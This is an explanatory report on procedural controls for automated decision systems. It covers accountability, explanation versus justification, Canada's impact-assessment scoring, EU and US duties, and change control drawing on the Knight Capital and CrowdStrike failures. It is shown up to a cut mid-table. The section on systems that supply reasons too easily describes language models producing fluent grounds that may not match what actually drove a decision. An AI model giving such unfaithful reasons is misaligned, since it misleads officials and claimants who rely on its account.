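# Procedural controls on automated decision systems, including systems that cannot explain their decisions

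## What procedural controls are, and why some systems cannot give reasons

Public agencies, banks, employers and landlords use automated decision systems. This software makes decisions about people or materially shapes decisions that humans make, for example by preparing a decision that an official or employee then signs. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similar definition, which includes both software that produces the decision and software that produces information on which a human relies, in whole or in part. The stricter rules in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation cover only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

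A procedural control is a required step that constrains how an organisation builds and uses an automated decision system, whatever model the system uses. Examples include impact assessments, independent tests, stored records, human review and appeals. The idea is older than computers. Under English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, judges who review a public decision mostly examine how the official reached it rather than its merits. They ask whether the official handed the decision to somebody else, ignored a relevant fact, relied on an irrelevant one or appeared biased. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them can sometimes be unlawful. Some of these checks are easy to apply to software. For example, a reviewer can check whether irrelevant facts entered a decision by looking at the data that went into the model. Other controls,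 such as a letter telling a claimant why she lost, depend on someone being able to say why the system decided as it did, which nobody can do for many learned systems.

### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, or 200 a week over 50 working weeks. A learned model, meaning a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote, scores each claim from 0 to 100. The office refuses every claim that scores 70 or more. About 10% of claims score that high, so the office refuses roughly 1,000 people a year, or 20 a week. If one in twenty refusals were wrong, it would wrongly refuse one person a week. The outside firm that supplied the model is the provider, and the office, which uses the model on people, is the deployer.

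The office can catch errors at four points, which correspond roughly to Cobbe and colleagues' stages of commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Before anyone builds the system, the office can write down what the model is for, whom it could harm and what the provider must hand over on request. The last item matters because information about the system may otherwise be withheld. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and counted as protected intellectual property.

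Before release, the office can have people who did not build the model test it on claims it has never processed. When deciding a claim, the office can store the claimant's data, the score and the model version, and have an official review the score before a refusal letter is sent. After the decision, it can allow appeals and audits. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* treats mistakes by learned models as unavoidable, and on that view an office without appeals or audits will make mistakes it cannot correct.

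### Who has to answer

These steps serve accountability, a word now used for almost any virtue of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, and Cobbe and colleagues adopt this definition. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why that was right. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

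In the benefits case, the actor is the office, its director or the provider. The forum might be a tribunal, an ombudsman, an audit office or a parliamentary committee. Bovens insists that the actor must face possible consequences, because otherwise it is only handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without being able to formally punish anyone. The consequences need only be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself.

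Bovens's definition excludes transparency and participation, which are often treated as accountability. If the office published the model's code on its website, it would be transparent, but no particular body would have to examine the code and no one at the office would have to answer questions about it. Consulting claimants' groups before launch would let them take part in a decision still to be made, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. An impact assessment therefore becomes part of accountability only when a tribunal or auditor later demands to see it and asks why the office went ahead.

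Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that records may describe what a machine did, but only a person or an organisation can answer for it. He opens with the Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in June 1996. A subroutine in the standby copy of the software failed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and the active copy crashed almost immediately afterwards because it was running the same computation. The inquiry board identified the fault precisely but spread responsibility over several functions in the programme, and no individual or team answered directly for the loss. Even a complete explanation of a failure does not determine who must answer for it, unless somebody has settled that beforehand.

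### Explanation and justification

Bovens's actor must both explain and justify, which are separate tasks. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as a description of how a decision came about, and a justification as reasons meant to make it acceptable. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) relays a similar distinction from earlier work, between how a system arrived at its prediction and why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. Whether a benefits decision is acceptable depends on the rule that governs the benefit.

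Kroll retells a medical case in which a correct explanation of a model's output did not justify acting on it. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and the models rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did so because asthma patients had died less often in the hospital's records. A hospital rule sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received closer monitoring and more aggressive treatment. A doctor who relied on the score to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that kept such patients alive.

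A decision can also be justified when nobody can explain the model's output. Suppose the benefits model gives a claim 82 points and nobody knows why. An official opens the file and finds savings above the legal limit. She can justify the refusal under the benefit rules without explaining the score. But if she wrote that the model had refused the claim because of the savings, she would be guessing. *Explaining Explanations in AI* passes on a warning about this substitution, in which an explainer attributes a decision to a more acceptable feature than the one that drove it.

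*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, instead treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which also includes why the decision was right and just. By that definition, the official in the example has only part of a justification. Separate definitions are more useful for opaque systems because they allow her to justify a result without knowing how the software reached it.

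The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, draws another distinction that cuts across this one. Its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. The benefits office could give all 10,000 claimants the same one, describing where the training data came from, how the office checked for bias and who is in charge. An outcome-based explanation explains one result, such as this claim's score of 74.

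Only some outcome-based explanations require knowledge of how the model works internally. The ICO lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Under "data", the office handling a claim would tell the claimant which facts about her it used and where it got them, so she could spot a wrong income figure. Under "responsibility", it would tell her how to get a human review. The office can do both even if no one understands the model. But for the rationale, the ICO expects the organisation to know how the model's components turned these inputs into this output.

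### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons an organisation may be unable to supply that rationale, and Cobbe and colleagues adopt her distinction. A company may keep its system secret to protect its business. The people examining the system may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the model may be so complex, and its mathematics so unlike human reasoning, that even experts with full access cannot follow it.

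All three can affect the same system. Suppose a claimant's lawyer asks for the benefits model and the provider refuses. A court order ends the secrecy, but the lawyer cannot read the file of program code and numbers she receives. She resolves the illegibility by hiring a statistician who can read it. He confirms which data the model takes in, how the provider fitted it and what arithmetic it performs, but the model is too complex for him to say in ordinary terms why her client scored 74. A learned model that is too complex to explain in this way, even for an expert with full access to it, is an opaque model.

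Cobbe and colleagues add that disclosure can also fail when an organisation overwhelms readers with material, deliberately or through carelessness. They say that staff often don't record the human choices around a model because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will ask. Better records of those choices would help, and staff can keep them without understanding the model.

### Why a rule list can print its reasons

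Suppose that the office had no learned model and used a short list of written rules:

1. If savings are above the legal limit, refuse and print "savings".
2. If more than three payslips are missing, refuse and print "payslips".
3. Otherwise, pay.

The program checks the conditions on the list in order and stops at the first one that holds. The same line of code triggers the refusal and prints the reason, so the printed word is a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what produced the output.

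Some learned models come close to this. Let *p* be the number of missing payslips and *a* the number of address changes in the past year, and suppose that fitting to past claims yields the formula

score = 20 + 8*p* + 6*a*.

A claim with four missing payslips and three address changes scores 20 + 32 + 18 = 70, and the office refuses it. The office can explain that the missing payslips added 32 points and the address changes added 18. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "glass-box". Its example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, so auditors can see which variables raise a score.

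A neural network inserts intermediate quantities between the inputs and the score. A tiny one with two of them, *u* and *v*, might be

*u* = max(0, *p* + *a* − 4)
*v* = max(0, *p* − *a*)
score = 40 + 10*u* + 5*v*.

The same claim now gives *u* = 3 and *v* = 1, hence a score of 75. But *u* and *v* correspond to nothing in benefits law or in ordinary speech. The fitting procedure settled on them because they reduced the error on past claims. Nor does an address change have a fixed weight any longer. What it adds depends on which of the two quantities are above zero:

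| Above zero | The score reduces to | Effect of one more address change within the row |
|---|---|---|
| both *u* and *v* | 15*p* + 5*a* | 5 points up |
| only *u* | 10*p* + 10*a* | 10 points up |
| only *v* | 40 + 5*p* − 5*a* | 5 points down |
| neither | 40 | none |

An official could still work with a table of four rows. A modest network, with 100 inputs and three layers of 1,000 intermediate quantities each, has about 2.1 million fitted parameters, and its table could in principle have 2 to the power of 3,000 rows. Far fewer would ever come up, but each of the year's 10,000 claims might well fall in a row of its own. The office could print a complete and accurate record of every multiplication behind a score of 74, but a claimant could do nothing with it. Post-hoc methods compute a shorter account afterwards, which may not match what the network did.

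Systems range gradually from legible to opaque, and Rystrøm and colleagues identify problems on both sides. Thousands of interacting hand-written rules can be too complex for a person to grasp, as can a regression with thousands of variables. A legible rule may still discriminate. For example, a rule that rejects anyone unemployed for more than six months in a row could exclude women on maternity leave. An auditor can point to the offending line in a rule list, but Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening model had no such line. The company had trained it on ten years of applications, and it used many weak signals together to mark down those that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports. According to Kroll, engineers and policymakers can examine and dispute a rule they write before it applies to anyone, whereas the details of a learned rule take shape inside the system and never go through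 that discussion.

He also observes that human offices are opaque in their own way, since no one requires officials to explain their decisions by describing what their neurons did. Whether a model's opacity is worse remains in dispute.

### Systems that supply reasons too easily

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, readily give reasons, but those reasons may not be what led to the decision. Suppose that the benefits office replaced its scoring model with a language model, gave it a claim file and asked for a decision with grounds. It would return a fluent paragraph, perhaps about missing payslips. A language model produces text in small pieces, computing each from the text so far using a very large number of fitted parameters. If the decision comes first, the model generates the grounds from text that already includes "refuse". It could plausibly cite missing payslips even if the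 claimant's postcode had been the deciding factor.

Asking the system to write its grounds before it decides helps only in part. The written grounds then influence the decision, but so does the rest of the file, and the grounds may leave out whatever in the file carried weight. Rystrøm and colleagues, drawing on other researchers' work, caution that such text may not reflect the real basis of a decision and that its persuasive tone can give it authority anyway. They worry in particular about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on software. An official who receives only a score of 74 knows that she has no reason for it, but if she receives a well-written paragraph, she may think she has one, and she cannot tell from the wording whether it is true.

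## Assessing the impact before the system is built

An impact assessment is a written judgement of whom a system may harm, how badly, and which controls it therefore needs. The organisation makes it before using the system, and ideally before building or buying it. Most of the judgement concerns the decision and the people subject to it. The benefits office can record that a refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, that many claimants are ill or disabled, and that the model uses payslips and addresses. It doesn't need to know why the model gives a particular claim a score of 74 to record any of this.

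Canada's federal government scores a system's expected impact, and the score determines which controls a department must adopt. European rules and American federal rules call for written assessments without a score.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments work under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute. The directive covers systems that only advise, so it would apply even if the benefits office just showed the score to an official who then decided. It does not cover software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. It would therefore cover the learned model that scores claims, but probably not a program that only compared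 savings with the statutory limit.

The main instrument is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the order of work. A department consults its lawyers at the concept stage, before it develops or buys anything. A team with mixed expertise gathers information about the clients, the data, the algorithm and the planned checks, and completes the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase. The result determines which controls the team builds in. Shortly before launch, the team completes the questionnaire again to confirm that the answers match the system as built, and publishes the final version. It then reviews the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

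The October 2025 version has 65 risk questions, worth at most 169 points in total. The last column below gives invented scores for the benefits office, assuming it is a Canadian department.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
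| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The office's raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56.2%. Scores up to 25% put a system in Level I, 26% to 50% in Level II, 51% to 75% in Level III and anything higher in Level IV. The benefits model is therefore in Level III, which means its expected impact is high.

Opacity adds little to the impact score. The algorithm area carries 15 points, about 9% of the total, and covers whether the algorithm's outputs can be explained, whether it keeps learning in use, and how it treats protected characteristics. One reason for the low weighting is that a wrongly refused claimant loses the same money whichever kind of model refused her. But it also means that an office could replace a rule list that prints its reasons with a neural network that gives none, and stay at the same impact level.

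### What one mitigation point changes

Another 41 questions cover what the department does to mitigate the risks. They are worth 75 points, 10 for consulting people and 65 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Only a department that earns at least 60 of these points (80%) may deduct 15% from its raw score.

If the benefits office has 60 mitigation points, its score becomes

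95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 47.8% of 169,

and the system drops to Level II. With 59 points the score remains 95 and the system remains in Level III. There is no partial credit, so 59 points are worth exactly as much as none. The same jump is open to any system with a raw score between 87 and 99.

The duties attached to the levels changed when the Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendment, lists the duties for each level, though the adopted wording may differ in detail.

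| Duty in the 2024 draft | With 60 points (Level II) | With 59 points (Level III) |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may take it; staff check quality and can override it | A human must take it |
| Approval to operate | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | The deputy head of the department |
| Staff training | General, according to role | Technical as well, and repeated |
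| Explanation of a refusal | The main factors behind the output | The same |

The first row matters most to claimants. It is also the best documented, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already drew the same line between Levels II and III before it was amended. At Level III, an official would have to make the final decision on all 200 claims a week, including approvals. At ten minutes a claim, that is about 33 hours, close to one full-time post. At Level II, the office could let the software refuse 20 people a week and have staff check only samples. That saving gives the office a strong motive to find the sixtieth point.

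The department might gain the point from something that has little to do with the refusals, such as a better plan for recording what claimants' groups say in consultations. The 2024 draft describes Level III impacts as difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing, and Level II impacts as likely reversible and short-term. Good consultation notes would not make it easier for a family to recover a home it lost after a wrongful refusal. A defender of the deduction could answer that earning 60 points takes a lot of work, that a department which has done it will probably make fewer errors, and that fewer departments would do it without a reward. These reasons support giving some credit for mitigation, but not removing the duty to have a human decide, particularly when a single point determines the result.

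The requirement in the last row of the table is hard to meet with an opaque model. From Level II upward, the draft requires the department to tell a refused client the principal factors behind the output, such as the weights of certain factors. Mitigation points do not affect this duty. In the benefits example, the department could meet it with the additive formula but not with the neural network. A team that completes the AIA at the start of design would discover this while it could still choose another model.

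### Who answers the questions

In Canada, the department that wants a system also scores its impact. Public Services and Procurement Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* assigns Level II to an assistant meant to clear a backlog of federal pay cases. The respondent named on the form belongs to Human Capital Management, the part of the department that is introducing the assistant. This is normal under the directive, and no one else knows the project as well, but it means that a team whose project gains from a low score decides how serious a given impact is.

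Publication and review by outside experts are both checks on such a team. The 2024 draft extends the expert review to cover the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system itself. However, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that the review applies only from Level II upward. A team that mistakenly rates its system at Level I therefore avoids review by the experts who might have noticed the error.

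The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put a machine-learning system for employment insurance work in Level I, with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points. If the department used that scale, the system scored 23.8%, and three more points would have put it in Level II. At Level I, the department did not have to arrange a peer review, notify clients or analyse effects on different population groups. The questions call for judgement, and an outsider who has only the completed form cannot tell whether another team would have scored the system the same way, though nothing in the figures suggests that anyone skewed the answers. Under the 2024 draft, at least the duty to notify clients applies from Level I.

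An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* let users complete the questionnaire as often as they needed during design and implementation. This helps an honest team see early which design would reduce the risk, but it also lets a less scrupulous team find out which answers would reduce the score.

A rule in the current instructions is more damaging. Anyone who does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent on mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it lowers the risk score when information is missing. Suppose that the benefits office's provider refuses to say anything about the algorithm, and that the lowest option on each of those nine questions scores zero. The office loses 11 points, and its total falls from 95 to 84, which is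 49.7%. The system then moves to Level II without a single mitigation point, and the office has to adopt fewer controls because the provider withheld information.

The instruction matters more when a team lacks information about a system than when the system is opaque. A team with an opaque model can usually answer correctly that the algorithm does not explain its outputs, and that answer adds to the risk score. The problem arises when a provider withholds what it knows, such as where the training data came from. Giving unknown risks the highest score would reverse the incentive by giving providers a commercial reason to answer. Without that change, the department can rely on its contract. The 2024 draft keeps an existing duty to retain the right to access and test proprietary systems in case of an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine them. This right is most useful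 if the department secures it before signing, while the provider still wants the sale.

There is little independent evidence on whether the scores predict harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that people consulted in an earlier review of the directive wanted better assessments that were easier to find, stronger oversight, and an examination of whether the existing requirements worked. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team responsible for the AIA calls it a work in progress. Testing the scores would require comparing departments' predictions with the errors, complaints and overturned decisions that followed. The 2024 draft would make departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, which may eventually provide the material for such a study.

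### Two European assessments

A benefits office in the European Union would face two assessments. The older one is the data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which an organisation must carry out before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. One of the regulation's examples of such processing is automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects. In the assessment, the office describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards.

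The newer assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, which applies to deployers, not providers. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do one for most systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including systems for judging eligibility for public benefits. Firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance must also do one. Before first using the system, the office would record how the system fits into its work, how long and how often it will be used, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The office would then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Where the data protection assessment already covers a point, the new one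 only has to complement it.

Neither assessment produces a numerical score, so offices have no particular score to aim for. But two offices with the same system may reach quite different conclusions, and an outsider has no common scale for comparing them. An office can complete either assessment for an opaque model, though it needs the provider's information about known risks and limits.

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. In June, before the delay became law, Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributed it largely to the slow development of technical standards on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.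 The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as the benefits model. Missing standards are a better reason to delay some parts of the assessment than others. The office cannot easily judge its oversight arrangements until the provider has documented the system properly, but it can list the groups that a wrongful refusal would hurt without any technical standard.

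### American agencies and the April 2026 deadline

In the United States, the duty comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's director known as M-25-21, requires agencies to adopt minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could have significant effects. If an agency cannot properly mitigate the risk, it must stop using the system. The memorandum binds only agencies and gives the public no rights, so a person could not rely on it in court to challenge an agency's refusal of a benefit.

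The practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, training, fail-safes, appeals and a way for users to send feedback. An agency can do all of these without being able to explain the model's outputs. The exemptions include pilots of limited scale and duration that the agency's chief AI officer has certified, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. In Canada, by contrast, a pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients counts as full use.

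Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses of AI into compliance or end them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with their published inventories of AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or returned them to a pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor said that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Other claims of compliance were less well supported. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring protocols were unfinished and no independent review had been completed. There was no information about an appeal process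 for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses.

Some agencies changed the label of an AI use from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of them Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. These uses then no longer had to meet the requirements. The new labels may well be right, since a records tool or an office assistant does not obviously make decisions about people, and a cautious official may have overclassified it the first time. Still, as in Canada, the agency that benefits from the lower label also chooses it, and readers cannot tell from a changed inventory entry whether the agency corrected a mistake or avoided a duty. FedScoop had already found from agencies' 2025 plans that some used more elaborate procedures than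 others to decide what was high-impact.

The Departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security's tools include a phone app that agents use to identify people by matching their photographs against a database. The department published its update in July. According to FedScoop (2026), it had by then generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact uses, and it no longer listed some uses as deployed and had ended others.

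### Assessments that come late or stop nothing

Much of the American exercise assessed systems that were already running. That is better than no assessment, but an office that has paid for a system, trained its staff and dismissed the officials who used to decide claims will look for ways to make the existing model acceptable. Canada's two-round procedure is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if the first round happens at the start. Even in Canada, systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 need no AIA until someone significantly modifies them. Retraining a model counts as such a modification only if it significantly affects what the model can do or how it works.

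No score on the Canadian questionnaire requires a department to abandon a system. A higher score brings more duties and requires more senior approval. At Level IV, approval must come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which could refuse. The government has considered bans, since its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* asked respondents which uses should be prohibited, but the 2024 draft that followed contains no list of banned uses.

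European data protection law goes further by requiring an office to consult the data protection authority before starting if its own assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority can then forbid the processing. The weak point is again self-assessment, because an office that judges the remaining risk acceptable need not consult anyone. M-25-21 requires the agency itself to stop, and the Veterans Affairs and Labor figures suggest that some did. The inventories do not show whether they stopped because an assessment found a danger or because the tools were not worth the paperwork.

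An office can give its own assessment more force by writing a stopping condition into it. Before seeing any results, the benefits office could record that it will not launch the system if more than 2% of refusals in a trial are wrong, a rate that would mean 20 people wrongly refused a year at full volume. Its director could still override the condition, but only in writing, and might have to defend that decision before a tribunal or auditor. Officials can count the wrong refusals from the claim files without explaining any of the system's scores.

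The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model legislation, has proposed rules that would leave less to the judgement of the agency deploying a system. Its *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* provide for an expert audit, a supervisory authority and a route for complaints. They also list which systems always need an assessment and which never do. Because the agency would not write these lists itself, it would find it harder to avoid an assessment by relabelling its system.

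### Whether to keep the duty

Colorado dropped its impact-assessment duty in 2026, and the case for doing so rests on the weaknesses above. A duty to assess takes staff time at every organisation, including small ones with harmless systems, and often produces a document that its own author has graded and that changes nothing. Even the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat concedes that the risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development. On this view, the effort would do more good if spent after the decision on notices, corrections and appeals, which benefit the person concerned.

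Appeals leave many errors uncorrected because many people do not appeal. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses one person a week, or about 50 a year. If one in five appealed and every appeal succeeded, about 40 people would still go without money they were owed, and the office would learn of only about ten errors. Those who do not appeal may be the people an assessment would have identified as vulnerable, such as those who are ill or who read the official language poorly.

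The American federal rules also don't support the idea that the duty to assess impact is merely a burden. M-25-21 directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", but it kept a significant number of the risk practices from the memorandum it replaced, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop.

The cost argument is strongest for minor systems. Exempting them can answer it, as long as someone other than the deployer decides which systems are minor. For a system that refuses people benefits, some later controls depend on what the office decides at this stage. It cannot reconstruct a disputed decision if nobody planned to store the inputs, and it cannot have outsiders test a model if the contract gives the office no access to it.

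## Controlling changes, releases and daily operation

An impact assessment describes a system at one moment, but the system keeps changing. The provider retrains the benefits model on newer claims, a programmer adds a data field, or an official moves the refusal threshold from 70 to 68. Any of these changes can introduce errors into a system that passed its assessment. Organisations guard against this with change control, a fixed series of steps between the request for a change and its use on real cases. They also monitor the system afterwards.

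### One change, from request to live use

Suppose the benefits office starts accepting electronic payslips, but the software still counts them as missing. The additive formula given earlier adds 8 points for each missing payslip, so a claimant who sends four electronic payslips scores 32 points too high. The office asks the provider to correct this.

| Step | Who does it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
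| Written requirement | The office's head of claims | A request that conflicts with benefits law, or that two people understand differently |
| Writing the change | A programmer at the provider | Slips that the author notices while working |
| Review | A second programmer | Errors the author overlooked, such as counting every attached file as a payslip |
| Automated tests | Software, on every new version | Damage to something that used to work, such as the count of paper payslips |
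| Approval | The office's quality manager, who does not report to the author | A skipped review, a failed test, a release rushed to meet a deadline |
| Release to a small share of claims | The office's operations staff | Faults that appear only with live data, such as an unfamiliar payslip format |
| Monitoring | The same staff, every week | Faults that develop slowly or that only a change in the claims exposes |
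| Rollback to the previous version | The same staff | No new faults, but it limits how many people a known fault harms |

Auditors call this division of work separation of duties. It guards against dishonesty, because a programmer who could write and release a change alone could make the software approve a relative's claim. More often it guards against ordinary mistakes, which a second reader may see more easily than the author. The approver should be independent, because someone whose boss has promised the change by Monday will find it hard to refuse.

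Several checks catch many more faults than one only if they overlook different faults. Suppose review catches half of all faults and the tests also catch half. If the tests catch half of the faults that reviewers overlook, 25 out of 100 faults get through. But if the person who wrote the change also explained it to the reviewer and wrote the tests, the change, the review and the tests may all rest on the same misunderstanding. In the worst case, the tests catch the same 50 faults as the reviewer, and the other 50 get through.

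### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody checked it.

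The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. So when marked orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and a rival that helped to rescue the company later merged with it. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

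Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. This gave little protection, because the stock exchange programme that the code was written for did not start until 1 August. A staged release tests only the functions that live cases use during each stage. If the benefits office tried out its payslip correction in a week when nobody sent an electronic payslip, it would not find out whether the correction worked.

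Knight's monitoring also failed. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, and exceeding one did not stop the orders.

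Knight's engineers made matters worse when they tried to roll back. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and marked orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well. Rolling back is safe only if the old version still works with everything that has changed around it. Suppose the benefits office's corrected software sends the model the number of payslips received, but the old model uses the number missing. If staff restored only the old model, it would count all six payslips as missing for a claimant who had sent them all. With one address change, she would score 20 + 48 + 6 = 74, and the office would refuse her claim. Staff can find such a mismatch beforehand by rehearsing the rollback on test claims.

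### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it released an update with new patterns for recognising attacks, and more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 input fields, and the software, which supplied only 20. The 12 fixed cases in the automated tests all accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. A separate checking program had approved the update because it was also written for 21 inputs.

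CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software at length, but it treated these updates as configuration data rather than code. It stress-tested the first update of a given type and did not repeat the test for each later one. It also did not release the updates in stages. After the crashes, it introduced canary releases, in which a small group of machines receives the update first and successively larger groups follow, with a waiting period before each step. If the first group had held 1% of the machines that crashed, the fault would have hit about 80,000 of them instead of 8 million. Waiting leaves customers exposed to new attacks for longer, but this fault appeared so quickly that even a short wait would have revealed it.

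Change control has to cover thresholds, data formats and letter templates as well as programs. The benefits office's refusal threshold is configuration data, so an official might lower it from 70 to 68 in a settings menu without changing code, and without review or tests. If 1% of the office's 10,000 yearly claims score 68 or 69, that change means another 100 refusals a year.

### Reviewing a model that nobody can read

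At both companies, an engineer could have found the fault by reading the right lines, but a retrained neural network has no such lines. The reviewer can read the training program and the description of the training data, and may notice that the data contains no claims with electronic payslips. However, retraining also changes nearly all the fitted parameters. For the modest network described earlier, a comparison of the old and new files would list about 2.1 million altered numbers.

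A request for a small change can also have wide effects. Retraining the network on corrected payslip counts may change the score of a claimant who has never sent an electronic payslip, whereas adding a condition to a rule list alters only the claims that meet it. The office therefore has to establish exactly which model it is running and measure what it does.

Version pinning deals with the first task. The office keeps using one identified version of the model, with the matching data preparation and threshold, until it approves another. This matters most when the model runs on the provider's computers, where the provider could replace it overnight. After the failure, CrowdStrike gave its customers more control over when and where they received updates. An office can write such control into its contract from the start.

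For the second task, the office keeps a fixed set of past claims whose correct outcomes officials have established, and runs every new version on it. It also compares the new version's decisions with the old one's, claim by claim. Suppose that it does this with 2,000 claims:

| | New model refuses | New model pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model refuses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Old model pays | 20 | 1,780 | 1,800 |
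| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

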